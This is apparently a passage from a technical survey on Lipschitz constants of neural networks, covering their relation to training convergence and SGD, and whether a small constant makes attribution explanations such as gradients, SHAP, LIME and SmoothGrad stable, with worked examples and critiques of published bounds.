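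| The training loss falls while the held-out loss rises | overfitting | stop earlier or get more data; a smaller step will not help |

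## What the input–output constant says about training

Convergence proofs use G and S, but a Lipschitz bound on a finished network limits only its input–output constant, L. Neither a small L nor easy training implies the other.

### Two models that separate the properties

The model f(x) = sin(1000θ)·x has a single parameter θ. Its slope in x is sin(1000θ), so L is at most 1 for every θ. Suppose we train it on one example with input 1 and true value 1, using half the squared error as the loss. The loss rises from 0 to 2 when θ moves by 0.003, and S is 2 million. The descent lemma guarantees progress only for step sizes below one millionth. With a step size of 0.001, a single step can move θ by 1.3, past about 200 peaks of the loss.

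The model f(x) = θ·sin(1000x) is the reverse case. Its output is linear in θ, so the loss is a parabola in θ with curvature at most 1, and gradient descent reaches the lowest loss with any step size below 2. But the slope in x can reach 1000|θ|, so a perfectly trained model with θ = 1 has L = 1000.

The first model multiplies its input by a rapidly varying function of θ, and the second multiplies it by a fixed 1,000. Ordinary networks instead multiply the input directly by trained weights, which creates a limited link between the gradient with respect to the input and the gradient with respect to the weights.

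### The link through the first layer

Suppose the first layer computes v = Wx and the rest of the network turns v into a single output. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to v.

1. Changing W by ΔW changes v by ΔWx. The gradient of the output with respect to W is therefore the matrix gxᵀ, whose Frobenius norm is ‖g‖‖x‖.
2. Changing x by Δx changes v by WΔx. The gradient with respect to x is therefore Wᵀg, whose length is at most ‖W‖‖g‖.
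3. Both gradients contain g. Eliminating it gives

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖∇_W f‖ / ‖x‖.

For example, let W have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), let g be (3, 4), and let x have norm 10. The weight gradient has norm 50, so the input gradient has norm at most 2 × 50/10 = 10. The input gradient is actually (6, 4), which has norm 7.2.

A network with a small L can still have a very large weight gradient. For example, f(x) = b·a·x with a = 0.001 and b = 1,000 returns x, so L = 1, but its gradient with respect to the weight a is 1,000x. The inequality limits the input gradient when the weight gradient is small, but only if W is not too large.

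These are gradients of the network's output. The gradient of the squared-error loss also contains the error as a factor, so it vanishes wherever the network fits the data. A vanishing loss gradient is the usual sign of convergence, but it does not bound L.

Lipschitz constants also limit how far a change to any layer's weights can move the network's output. If a layer receives a vector z and its weight matrix changes by ΔW, its output changes by at most ‖ΔW‖‖z‖. The later layers multiply that change by at most the product of their Lipschitz constants. With ‖z‖ = 10 and twenty later layers of constant 2, a weight change of norm 0.001 could move the network's output by up to about 10,500. If every later layer has a constant of at most 1, the output moves by at most 0.01.

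A network of 1-Lipschitz layers therefore has a usable gradient bound G, provided that the vectors entering each layer and the slope of the loss are bounded. A small L for the whole network does not guarantee a usable G. In the example with a and b, L is 1, but the layer after a has a constant of 1,000. Knowing G also does not determine S, which the descent lemma requires.

### Flat minima and small input gradients

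Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, applied the first-layer inequality to networks that fit their training data perfectly. At a perfect fit, the Hessian of the squared-error loss is simply the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples, where ∇f is the gradient of the output in all the weights. The remaining terms contain the errors, which are zero. The trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries, is then the average squared weight gradient. It follows that

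average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) · trace.

So if the loss curves little at such a minimum, the input gradients at the training examples are small on average. (Ma and Ying call the trace "flatness", although a larger value means a sharper minimum.)

The learning rate η matters because SGD cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size. Ma and Ying proved that, at a stable solution, the average squared slope of the output with respect to each parameter is at most 2/η. They also proved limits on higher powers of the slopes, and those limits are stricter for smaller batches.

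A model with one parameter illustrates the effect of batch size. Suppose the output has slope a in the parameter for half the examples and slope 0 for the rest. Each full-batch step multiplies the parameter's error by 1 − ηa²/2, so the solution is stable when a² is below 4/η. With one example per batch, a step either leaves the error unchanged or multiplies it by 1 − ηa², so the average squared error grows when a² exceeds 2/η. Single-example batches therefore rule out some solutions where full-batch training could settle.

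The resulting limit on the input gradients is loose because the proof has to allow for every parameter reaching its own limit at once. For a network with 100,000 parameters, ‖W‖ = 2.27, inputs of length at least 10 and η = 0.1, the limit allows a root-mean-square input gradient as large as 321.

The experiments are more encouraging. Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate and batch size, and measured the root-mean-square weight gradient and input gradient of each solution over the training data. The two gradients were strongly correlated, and large learning rates and small batches tended to make both small. On Fashion-MNIST, the norm of the first layer's weights rose from 1.03 to 2.01 in the first 10,000 steps but only to 2.27 by step 50,000, so growth in ‖W‖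 did not undo the effect.

These results are averages over training examples, whereas L is set by the steepest point anywhere. Ma and Ying extend the limit to nearby inputs, because moving an input from x to x′ has the same effect as changing W by at most ‖W‖‖x′ − x‖/‖x‖. With ‖W‖ = 2 and ‖x‖ = 10, a move of 0.5 corresponds to a weight change of at most 0.1. If the weight gradient stays moderate over that range of weights, so does the input gradient. This condition is an assumption about the trained network, and it does not limit the gradient at inputs far from the data.

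*On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* similarly connects the two gradients for SGD. It identifies the curvature of the loss and the distance of the parameters from their starting values as important factors. In its experiments, the empirical constant rose and fell, and was closely correlated with the test error.

### How the product bound moves during training

In *Optimization-Induced Dynamics of Lipschitz Continuity in Neural Networks*, Luo, McDermott and colleagues (2025) model how SGD changes the product of the layers' spectral norms. They call this product the Lipschitz constant, but it is an upper bound on the constant and may rise even if the constant does not.

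The model has three forces.

- **Gradient drift.** Let v be the direction that W stretches most and u the direction of the result. A small change ΔW alters the spectral norm by about uᵀΔWv, so the norm rises or falls depending on how the gradient lines up with u and v.
- **Growth from noise and curvature.** Random batches add noise to each step, and noise that averages zero still raises the norm on average. For example, the matrix with the single column (3, 0) has norm 3, and adding either 0.4 or −0.4 to its second entry gives 3.03. The effect is stronger when the two largest singular values are close. Adding 0.1 to an off-diagonal entry raises the norm by 0.002 if the singular values are 3 and 1, but by 0.021 if they are 3 and 2.9.
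- **Random fluctuation.** Noise along u and v moves the norm up or down. For large batches, the variance of the bound is inversely proportional to the batch size, so batches four times as large halve its standard deviation.

Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), describes the experiments in more detail. Luo trained a five-layer convolutional network for 39,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without regularisers such as batch normalisation. The bound computed from the model closely followed the measured one. This comparison checks that the three forces account for the changes, but it does not forecast them, because the computation uses gradients recorded during the same run.

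Luo then extended one CIFAR-10 run to 344,370 steps, by which point training accuracy was 99.996% and test accuracy 68.5%. Gradient drift was the strongest force. The contribution from noise was typically about a tenth as large, but it stayed positive throughout, and the bound was still rising at the end. Luo argues that the bound must grow without limit because the noise contribution is always positive. Positivity alone doesn't guarantee this, because gradient noise shrinks as the loss approaches zero, and infinitely many shrinking increases can have a finite total. The proof that L tends to infinity as cross-entropy loss tends to zero is a firmer reason to expect unlimited growth.

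The experiment on label noise used a small fully connected network on MNIST. The more labels Luo replaced with random ones, the lower the bound. In the model, the gradients from random labels cancel on average, which weakens the drift. If drift alone would have multiplied the bound by 16, making half the labels random reduces that factor to 4.

The cancellation fails once a network starts to memorise individual wrong labels. It then has to give different answers for similar images, so its output must change more steeply between them. A low bound on noisy data may therefore mean only that the network has learned little.

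Luo compared twelve batch sizes from 32 to 384, and the variance of the bound matched the model's prediction. The model also implies that noise pushes the bound up more strongly when batches are small, whereas Ma and Ying found smaller input gradients with small batches. Both can be right, because the bound is a product of weight norms, while Ma and Ying's result concerns the average slope at the training data. Batch size may also affect the drift.

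### Learning-rate decay

The total distance the weights move during training is at most the sum of the step sizes. If the steps shrink fast enough for that sum to stay finite, the weight norms stay bounded, and so does L. *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (Sung, Kratsios and Forman, 2025) uses this idea to prove a bound for two-layer networks. If the schedule limits each step according to the current weights, the data and a decaying rate, then with high probability L stays below a fixed bound throughout training.

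The bound grows in proportion to the network's width, so it is small only in a relative sense. In one experiment, a network of width 250 learned sin(x), whose Lipschitz constant is 1. For that width and an activation with Lipschitz constant 1, the theorem's bound is above 250.

Sung and colleagues also prove that, despite the decay, the smallest gradient norm in T steps still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, as it does in ordinary gradient descent. But step sizes that decay too quickly can stall training. On the loss ½θ², steps of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on never bring θ below about 36% of its starting value. The theorem avoids such stalling by allowing the schedule's free constants to be as large as necessary, but larger constants also raise the bound on L. The theorem also caps the step size at 1/G, where G is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, whereas the descent lemma requires a cap of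 1/S.

In the paper's small experiments, constant and decaying learning rates gave equally good predictions. The paper is inconsistent about how the choice of rate affected L. According to the abstract, networks trained at a constant rate were about as regular as those trained with decay, but according to the experimental section, L was significantly smaller and less variable with decay.

Decaying the learning rate does not always make L small, even though it limits how far the weights travel. Ma and Ying found smaller input gradients with large learning rates, which prevent training from settling at sharp minima.

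### Wide networks and lazy training

A very wide network can fit its training data while each weight hardly moves, a regime called lazy training. The output then changes almost linearly with the parameters, while θ·sin(1000x) is exactly linear in θ. This makes the squared-error loss nearly quadratic in the parameters, and gradient descent can reach zero loss for almost any set of labels.

Training can converge reliably in this way even when L is very large. Suppose two training inputs are 0.001 apart and have true values 0 and 1. Any network that fits both has an L of at least 1,000, however smoothly it trained.

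### Does limiting the constant steady training?

The best-known case for the constraint comes from image generators of the 2010s. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces images and a second network, the critic, scores how real they look. The generator learns by following the slope of the critic's score with respect to the image. The critic's input–output constant therefore directly limits the generator's training signal, which does not happen in ordinary training.

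In the Wasserstein GAN (2017), Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou trained the critic to widen the gap between its average scores for real and generated images, while limiting its Lipschitz constant. The limit stops the critic from widening the gap indefinitely by scaling up its scores. When the limit is 1, the widest possible gap measures how far apart the two sets of images are.

The Lipschitz constraint also keeps the generator's gradient from vanishing. If a real image is at 1 and a generated one at 0, the best 1-Lipschitz critic has slope 1 between them. A classifier that applies a sigmoid to 100(x − 0.5) separates them almost perfectly, but its slope at 0 is about 10⁻²⁰, so the generator learns almost nothing from it. Miyato and colleagues designed spectral normalisation to stabilise the same kind of training.

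A small Lipschitz constant for the critic does not guarantee that training converges, though. Suppose the real image is at 0, the generated one is at θ, and the critic's score is ψx. With step size η, the critic changes ψ by −ηθ to favour the real image, and the generator changes θ by ηψ to raise the generated image's score. If both update at once, θ² + ψ² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at each step, so they spiral away from the solution at θ = ψ = 0. Restricting ψ to between −1 and 1 stops the spiral from widening forever, but θ and ψ continue to circle.

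The success of these generators is also imperfect evidence about the constraint, because the Wasserstein GAN introduced the constraint and a new loss function together. Diffusion models, which have no critic, have since replaced most of these generators.

Elsewhere, the benefit seems to come from controlling individual layers. Newhouse and colleagues found that their transformer without layer normalisation trained only when they capped its weight norms. Even then, its Lipschitz bound was 10²⁶⁴.

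Batch normalisation is evidence that steady training does not require a small L. It rescales each feature using the values in the current batch, and in practice it steadies training. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that batch normalisation can make the output's Lipschitz constants in both the input and the parameters grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix has spectral norm 1 and there are no nonlinear activations.

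For instance, suppose a batch has two examples with two features each, and normalization omits the usual subtraction of the average. Each feature's two values form a vector of length 1. Each layer mixes the features by a 30-degree rotation and rescales both vectors to length 1. Parallel vectors stay parallel, but the tangent of a small angle between them doubles at every layer, so twenty layers turn an angle of a millionth of a radian into 46 degrees. As a function of the batch, this network has a Lipschitz constant above 500,000.

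These weights are a worst case, and training may never produce them. A finished network also normally uses stored averages instead of batch values, which makes each normalisation layer a fixed scaling. But the theorem does limit some convergence guarantees for losses with kinks. The number of steps in these guarantees grows as a power of the loss's Lipschitz constant, and Soleymani and colleagues point out that for deep normalised networks this number can be exponential in the number of parameters.

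### What a measured L reveals about a training run

A Lipschitz bound can prove that a network does not fit its training data perfectly. If the bound is 500 and two training inputs 0.001 apart have true values 0 and 1, the two predictions differ by at most 0.5, so at least one of them is wrong by 0.25 or more. More generally, each pair of training inputs has a ratio, the difference in their true values divided by the distance between them. A perfect fit is impossible if the bound is below the largest of these ratios, but a bound above it is compatible with any loss.

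The final value of L does not show whether training settled. In the one-weight model with input 10 and true value 5, the weights 0.5 and −0.5 both give L = 0.5. The model fits the example exactly at 0.5, but at −0.5 it has a loss of 50 and a loss gradient of −100.

Tracking L during training is a limited guide to whether the network has converged. In Luo's long training run, the product bound was still rising when the network already classified nearly all its training images correctly. A constant L does not prove convergence either, because L also stops changing when the learning rate has decayed almost to zero, even if the loss is still high.

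## Whether a stable output has a stable explanation

People who rely on explanations usually need them to be stable too. If two nearly identical patients receive the same diagnosis, a doctor will expect the same symptoms to get high explanation scores. A small input–output constant L keeps the two outputs close, but whether it also keeps the explanations close depends on how the explanation method computes its scores.

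### How the common methods assign scores

The simplest attribution is the gradient. Integrated gradients refines this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies each feature's average by the feature's actual value minus its baseline value.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The weights of the simple model are the scores.

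SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, compares the model's outputs with and without each feature. To "remove" a feature, it substitutes a baseline value or averages over values from the data. A feature's effect can depend on which others are present, so SHAP averages the effect over all orders of adding the features. For example, let the output be x₁x₂, the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Whichever feature is added second raises the output from 0 to 6, so SHAP gives each feature a score of 3. The gradient at the same input is (3, 2).

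### Why a small L does not steady the gradient

The function sin(100x)/100 from the first section belongs to the family ε·sin(x/ε). For every ε, L is 1 and the output stays between −ε and ε, but the gradient, cos(x/ε), changes sign when x moves by πε. The gradient's Lipschitz constant is 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

L bounds the length of the gradient, but a stable gradient explanation needs a bound on how fast the gradient changes, which is the curvature of the output. If the output's Hessian with respect to the input has spectral norm at most K, an input change δ changes the gradient by at most K‖δ‖. A ReLU network has no finite K on any region that contains a kink. For example, |x| has L = 1, but its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Networks built from MaxMin also have kinks, so a 1-Lipschitz classifier with good certificates can still have unstable gradient explanations.

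L limits the change only weakly, since two gradients of length at most L can differ by at most 2L. This limit rarely helps, because software usually rescales the scores before drawing them as a heat map. For example, dividing a network's output by 1,000 makes L and every gradient 1,000 times smaller but leaves the rescaled heat map unchanged.

With two features, the explanation can change completely while the output stays the same. Let the output be the distance from the origin, √(x₁² + x₂²), so that L = 1. At (0.1, 0) the gradient is (1, 0), which attributes the output entirely to the first feature. At (0, 0.1) the gradient is (0, 1), which attributes it entirely to the second. The output is 0.1 at both points, and the points are about 0.14 apart.

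Integrated gradients is steadier, but its scores can still be unstable. They add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, so a small L keeps their total stable, but it doesn't stabilize how that total is divided between features. For the function ε·sin((x₁ − x₂)/ε) with the baseline (0, 0), the scores are 1 and −1 at (1, 1) but both 0 at (1 + πε, 1), even though the output is 0 at both inputs.

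### Scores based on differences in output

SHAP scores are computed from differences between outputs, which L does limit. For the last function, with the same baseline, no SHAP score exceeds 1.5ε in size. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves a general bound for removal-based methods such as SHAP. For SHAP with d features and baseline values, the argument is as follows.

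1. Choose a set of features to keep and replace the rest with their baseline values. If two inputs differ by δ, the altered inputs differ by no more than that, so their outputs differ by at most L‖δ‖.
2. Each SHAP score is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs. It therefore changes by at most 2L‖δ‖.
3. There are d scores, so the l2 length of the change in the whole explanation is at most 2√d · L‖δ‖.

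For a 28 × 28 image, the factor 2√d is 56. The same bound holds for occlusion, which removes one feature at a time from the full input. The bound is half as large for RISE, which scores a feature by the average output over random sets of features that include it.

The bound gets worse if the replacement values depend on the remaining features. Some versions of SHAP choose values this way to avoid unrealistic inputs, such as a tall adult who weighs 20 kilograms. Lin and colleagues show that the constant then rises from L to L + 2BM, where B caps the size of the output and M caps how fast the distribution of the removed features shifts with the remaining ones. For two Gaussian features with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.99, their formula gives M ≈ 5. A model with L = 1 and B = 1 then has a constant of about 11 instead of 1.

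These bounds apply to exact scores, but software usually estimates SHAP scores from random samples, and L does not control the sampling error. LIME has a further problem with tabular data. Its usual version first sorts feature values into bins, so two inputs on either side of a bin edge can get quite different explanations, however smooth the network is.

### Attacks that change only the explanation

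Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small changes to an image that alter the explanation but not the predicted class, which is what an ordinary adversarial attack tries to change. Their program takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that shifts the explanation's scores most, and keeps the change to each pixel within a fixed limit. Of the images that kept the predicted class, it returns the one whose explanation changed most. Each step requires the gradient of a gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. They therefore computed the steps on a copy of the network that replaced the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, and tested the resulting images on the original network.

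They attacked explanations produced by raw gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT for 512 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly. When random noise shifted each pixel value by 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Deliberate attacks were far more effective than random noise, and integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack. One attack moved the high scores from a lorry to the cloud above it.

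Explanations that point to influential training examples were also fragile. In a test on pictures of roses and sunflowers, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after an attack of the same size.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new explanation in advance. If h is the explanation, g the network's output and x the original image, they searched for an image x′ that minimises

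‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

The first term moves the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps the output close to its original value. The attack could make the heat map for a picture of a dog match that of a cat, or make a heat map spell out that it had been manipulated. It worked on all six explanation methods tested, with 100 ImageNet images for each. No predicted class changed, and the output vector typically changed by about 0.001.

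### The curvature account

Both papers trace the problem to curvature. A small perturbation δ changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the output in the input. A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient explanation cannot be attacked. Ghorbani and colleagues work out the next simplest case, a model q(w·x) that passes a weighted sum through one curved function. The relative change in every score is then

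(w·δ) · q″/q′.

If an attacker moves every pixel by t in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals t times the l1 norm of w. For a weight vector of length 1 with entries of equal size, this is t√d, which is 28t for a 28 × 28 image and 388t for a 224 × 224 colour image. The same change per pixel therefore has a larger effect in a larger image. In this simple model, this perturbation also moves the output most, so testing the output would reveal the attack. In deep networks, the direction that most changes the explanation can be nearly perpendicular to the one that most changes the prediction.

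Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves an input along this surface keeps the output fixed, while the gradient turns as fast as the surface bends. For the distance function above, the surfaces are circles, and moving 0.157 along a circle of radius 0.1 turns the gradient by 90 degrees.

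Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for softplus networks, the gradient's direction changes along a surface of constant output by at most the surface's largest curvature times the length of the path. That curvature is at most βC, where β sets how sharply the softplus bends and C depends on the weights. As β increases, the softplus approaches a ReLU and the bound grows without limit.

Their remedy is to keep the ReLU network for predictions and compute the explanation from a copy that replaces ReLU with softplus, with β near 1. In their tests, this restored the original explanation for all six methods, and the smoothed explanations were much harder to attack directly. However, the explanation then describes a slightly different network. At β = 1, the softplus of 0 is 0.69, while the ReLU of 0 is 0.

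Training can also make a network's explanations more stable. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) trained a digit classifier against attacks on its explanations. This made its gradient explanations significantly more stable and had little effect on accuracy.

### Averaging over noise

There is a way to get a stable gradient explanation from L alone. SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. The exact average has a Lipschitz constant that depends only on L and σ:

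1. Write the averaged gradient as the expected value of ∇f(x + σZ), where Z is standard Gaussian noise.
2. Moving x slightly in a direction u has the same effect as shifting the noise distribution. The average therefore changes at a rate equal to the expected value of ∇f(x + σZ)(Z·u), divided by σ.
3. The gradient has length at most L, so this rate is at most L/σ times the expected size of Z·u.
4. Z·u is a standard normal number, with an average size of √(2/π), or about 0.80.

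The constant is therefore at most 0.80 L/σ. No bound on curvature enters, and neither does the number of features.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) states a smaller constant, L/(2σ), which is wrong. For L = 1 and σ = 0.1 it gives 5, but the averaged gradient of |x| has a slope of 8.0 at zero, and that of ε·sin(x/ε) with ε = 0.1 reaches a slope of 6.1. The error is in a lemma that treats the area between two probability densities as equal to their total variation distance, when it is twice that distance. Correcting the lemma gives L/σ, or 10. The calculation above gives a tighter bound of 8.0, which |x| attains, so the published constant is too small by a factor of 1.6.

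The correction doesn't change their main conclusion, and it agrees with older work. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) gives a constant of L√d/u for convex functions when the noise is uniform in a ball of radius u. Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, and setting u to that length gives L/σ.

The value of the guarantee depends on σ. With L = 1 and σ = 0.1, moving the input by 0.01 changes the explanation by at most 0.08, but the bound allows a move of 0.25 to reverse the explanation completely. A larger σ gives a stronger guarantee but averages over a wider region. For ε·sin(x/ε) with ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the averaged gradient is below 10⁻²¹ everywhere. This is a sensible summary of a function that is flat at the scale of the noise, but it no longer gives the slope at any point. A loose L also weakens the guarantee, since a product bound of 19,248 would give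 a constant of about 154,000.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of LIME has the same expected scores as SmoothGrad. This version draws its samples from the same Gaussian, weights them equally and fits a linear model. The corrected constant therefore also applies to it, but not to standard LIME, which uses bins.

Real software averages over a finite number n of samples. If it reuses the same noise for every input, the average for a ReLU network still jumps by up to 2L/n whenever one sample crosses a kink. If it draws fresh noise each time, the same input gets a slightly different explanation on each run.

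In experiments on small networks, Agarwal and colleagues found that the two methods nearly agreed after about 100 samples and that neighbouring inputs got nearly identical explanations. But they had scaled the features of the two real datasets to standard deviation 1 and mostly used σ = 1, so each average covered a large part of the data and the explanations could be expected to vary little.

### When most pairs of inputs behave well

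A single steep place sets L for the whole network, even if no real input comes near it. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, therefore use a condition that only has to hold for most pairs of inputs. A function f is probabilistically Lipschitz, with constant L, radius r and failure rate α, if

P( |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖, given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − α

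for two random inputs x and x′ from the data. They measure an explanation method in the same way. Its "astuteness" is the probability that two inputs within r of each other get explanations that differ by at most λ‖x − x′‖.

Their theorem for SHAP guarantees an astuteness of at least 1 − β, for some β ≥ α, when λ = 2√d · L in the l2 norm. If the Lipschitz condition holds for every pair of inputs, including those with features removed, α and β are zero, and the theorem gives the same constant as Lin and colleagues' argument.

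The probabilistic version is weaker than it looks, because SHAP runs the network on inputs with some features removed, and such inputs may never occur in the data. Khan and colleagues say that β approaches α when these inputs are very rare. But the rarer they are, the less α depends on how the network behaves on them. Suppose all the data have both features between 1 and 2, and the network computes ReLU(1 − x₁) · sin(1000x₂). The output is 0 on all the data, so α = 0 for any positive L. SHAP with a baseline of zero evaluates the network at x₁ = 0, where the output changes steeply with x₂. The scores are −½ sin(1000x₂) and ½ sin(1000x₂), and each can change by 1 when x₂ moves by 0.003.

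The same function is a counterexample to their theorem for occlusion-type methods, which they state with failure rate α and no further condition. Anyone using these results should estimate the failure rate on both real inputs and inputs with features removed.

The experiments covered seven datasets, four classifiers and three explanation methods. In all 84 combinations, the measured astuteness, averaged over a range of λ, was above the predicted minimum. The average gap ranged from 0.003 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the prediction was often very loose. Khan and colleagues set r to the median distance between training points, which counts half of all pairs as neighbours, so the test provides little evidence about very similar inputs.

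They also trained a four-layer network with strong, weak and no limits on its weights. The stronger the limit, the smaller the λ at which astuteness reached 1. This supports the idea that smoother networks have more stable explanations, but the smaller λ could also come from smaller outputs. Dividing a network's output by 10 also divides its SHAP scores by 10, so astuteness reaches 1 at a tenth of the previous λ, even though the same features matter.

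### Measuring stability directly

The most common measure is the local Lipschitz estimate that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018. For an explanation φ and an input x, it is

L̂(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where the maximum is over all x′ within a distance r of x. They used r = 0.1. Many explanation methods are not differentiable, so gradient ascent cannot find the worst x′. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the ratios found so far and uses it to choose the next x′ to try. They allowed 200 explanations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Like any search, this gives only a lower bound on the local constant. For data made of categories, where tiny changes are meaningless, they took the maximum over real test inputs within r.

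On handwritten digits, small changes to the input affected every method, LIME most of all. LIME and SHAP were less stable overall than gradient methods, which seems to contradict the theory that differences in output are more stable than slopes. There are three possible explanations. On tabular data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mostly explained random forests, whose outputs jump and so have no finite L. LIME and SHAP also rely on random samples, and dividing by a small distance between inputs magnifies the sampling noise. If two runs on the same image differ by 0.01, two images 0.001 apart can give a ratio of 10 even if the network treats them identically. Finally, the scores have different units, since a gradient is a change in output per unit of input and a SHAP score is a change in output.

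The estimate is still in use. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) computed it from 30 samples around each input and found that SHAP scores were less stable where the classes overlap. They proposed withholding explanations where the model has seen too little data.

### When the network itself is unstable

A changed explanation is not necessarily a faulty one. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient is correct both before and after their attacks, and that the fragility belongs to the network. The example ε·sin(x/ε) bears them out, since the slope really is 1 at zero and −1 at πε. An explanation that reported the same slope at both points would be wrong. (Whether stable explanations are also faithful is a separate question.)

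Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Suppose a classifier relies partly on background noise, and on different parts of it in different images. Someone debugging the classifier wants the explanation to include those background pixels, but someone studying the objects in the images needs only the features that the model uses consistently. In that second case, the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

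Chirag Agarwal and colleagues proposed three metrics in 2022 meant to allow for an unstable model. Relative input stability divides the percentage change in the explanation's scores by the percentage change in the input, so rescaling the output no longer matters. Relative output stability divides by the change in the output instead, and relative representation stability by the change in the network's internal values. The last two metrics therefore penalize a method less for a shift in its scores if the network shifted too.

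Dividing the change in an explanation by the change in output can penalize correct gradients. The function ε·sin(x/ε) has the same output at x = 0 and x = πε, but its gradient is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second. Relative output stability therefore gives these two correct gradients the worst possible rating. If a network first computes x/ε, that internal value changes by π between the two inputs, and relative representation stability divides by the internal change instead. But the result then depends on which layer is used.

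The metrics also rank methods differently in practice. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 explanation methods on three image datasets and three network architectures. The table gives the ranks of five methods, where 1 is the most stable. Max sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a neighbourhood, not divided by the distance.

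| Method | Local Lipschitz estimate | Max sensitivity | Relative input stability | Relative output stability | Relative representation stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 7 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Expected gradients | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Kernel SHAP | 17 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. It ranks first on all three relative metrics, while integrated gradients ranks first on the other two and below the middle on the relative ones. An author could present either method as the most stable by choosing the metric. The only result consistent across all five metrics is that LIME and Kernel SHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, do poorly.

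Klein and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad and found no substantial gain in stability. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives an upper limit for the exact average but does not guarantee an improvement at every noise level and sample size. Anyone who adds noise to improve stability should therefore measure whether it did.

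## Whether stability is evidence of explainability

In most accounts of explainability, an explanation must give a reason that a person can understand and must be faithful to the model, but published definitions differ in emphasis.

- *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines interpretability as a property of the model itself: how far a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone. By this definition, good heat maps do not make a deep network interpretable.
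- Klein and colleagues score explanations separately on faithfulness, on stability under small changes and on how easy they are to understand.
- *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler model of the network. It should correctly answer chosen questions, such as what the output would be if someone changed one internal value.

Zhu and colleagues add that the quality of an explanation depends on what its users need. In some of these accounts, explanations should withstand small disturbances, but unlike "mathematical explainability", none of them counts a stable output as an explanation.

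### Stability without readability, and the reverse

A network of twenty random 100 × 100 orthogonal matrices, with a MaxMin activation between each consecutive pair, has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, because each layer preserves the length of small changes. But nobody could tell from its 200,000 random weights why one output is higher than another.

A lender might refuse applicants with incomes below 20,000 and accept all others. Applicants just below and just above the threshold get opposite decisions, however close their incomes are, so the rule has no finite Lipschitz constant. Yet anyone can predict every decision, give the reason for it and say what would change it.

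The lender could also compute the score "income minus 20,000" and refuse when it is negative. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Rescaling the score changes the constant but not the reason for any refusal.

### Stable explanations that are empty

An attribution method that gives every feature a score of 1, regardless of the input or model, is perfectly stable, with a Lipschitz constant of 0, but it explains nothing about the model.

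Real methods can fail in the same way. The gradient of the lender's rule is zero at every income except 20,000, where it does not exist. For an applicant who earns 15,000, the gradient explanation therefore gives income a score of zero, although the decision depended only on income. The score is also zero at 14,000 and 16,000, so the explanation would pass a stability test.

### Randomising the network

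*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether an explanation depends on the model by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and explaining the same image again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation of what the trained network learned should change.

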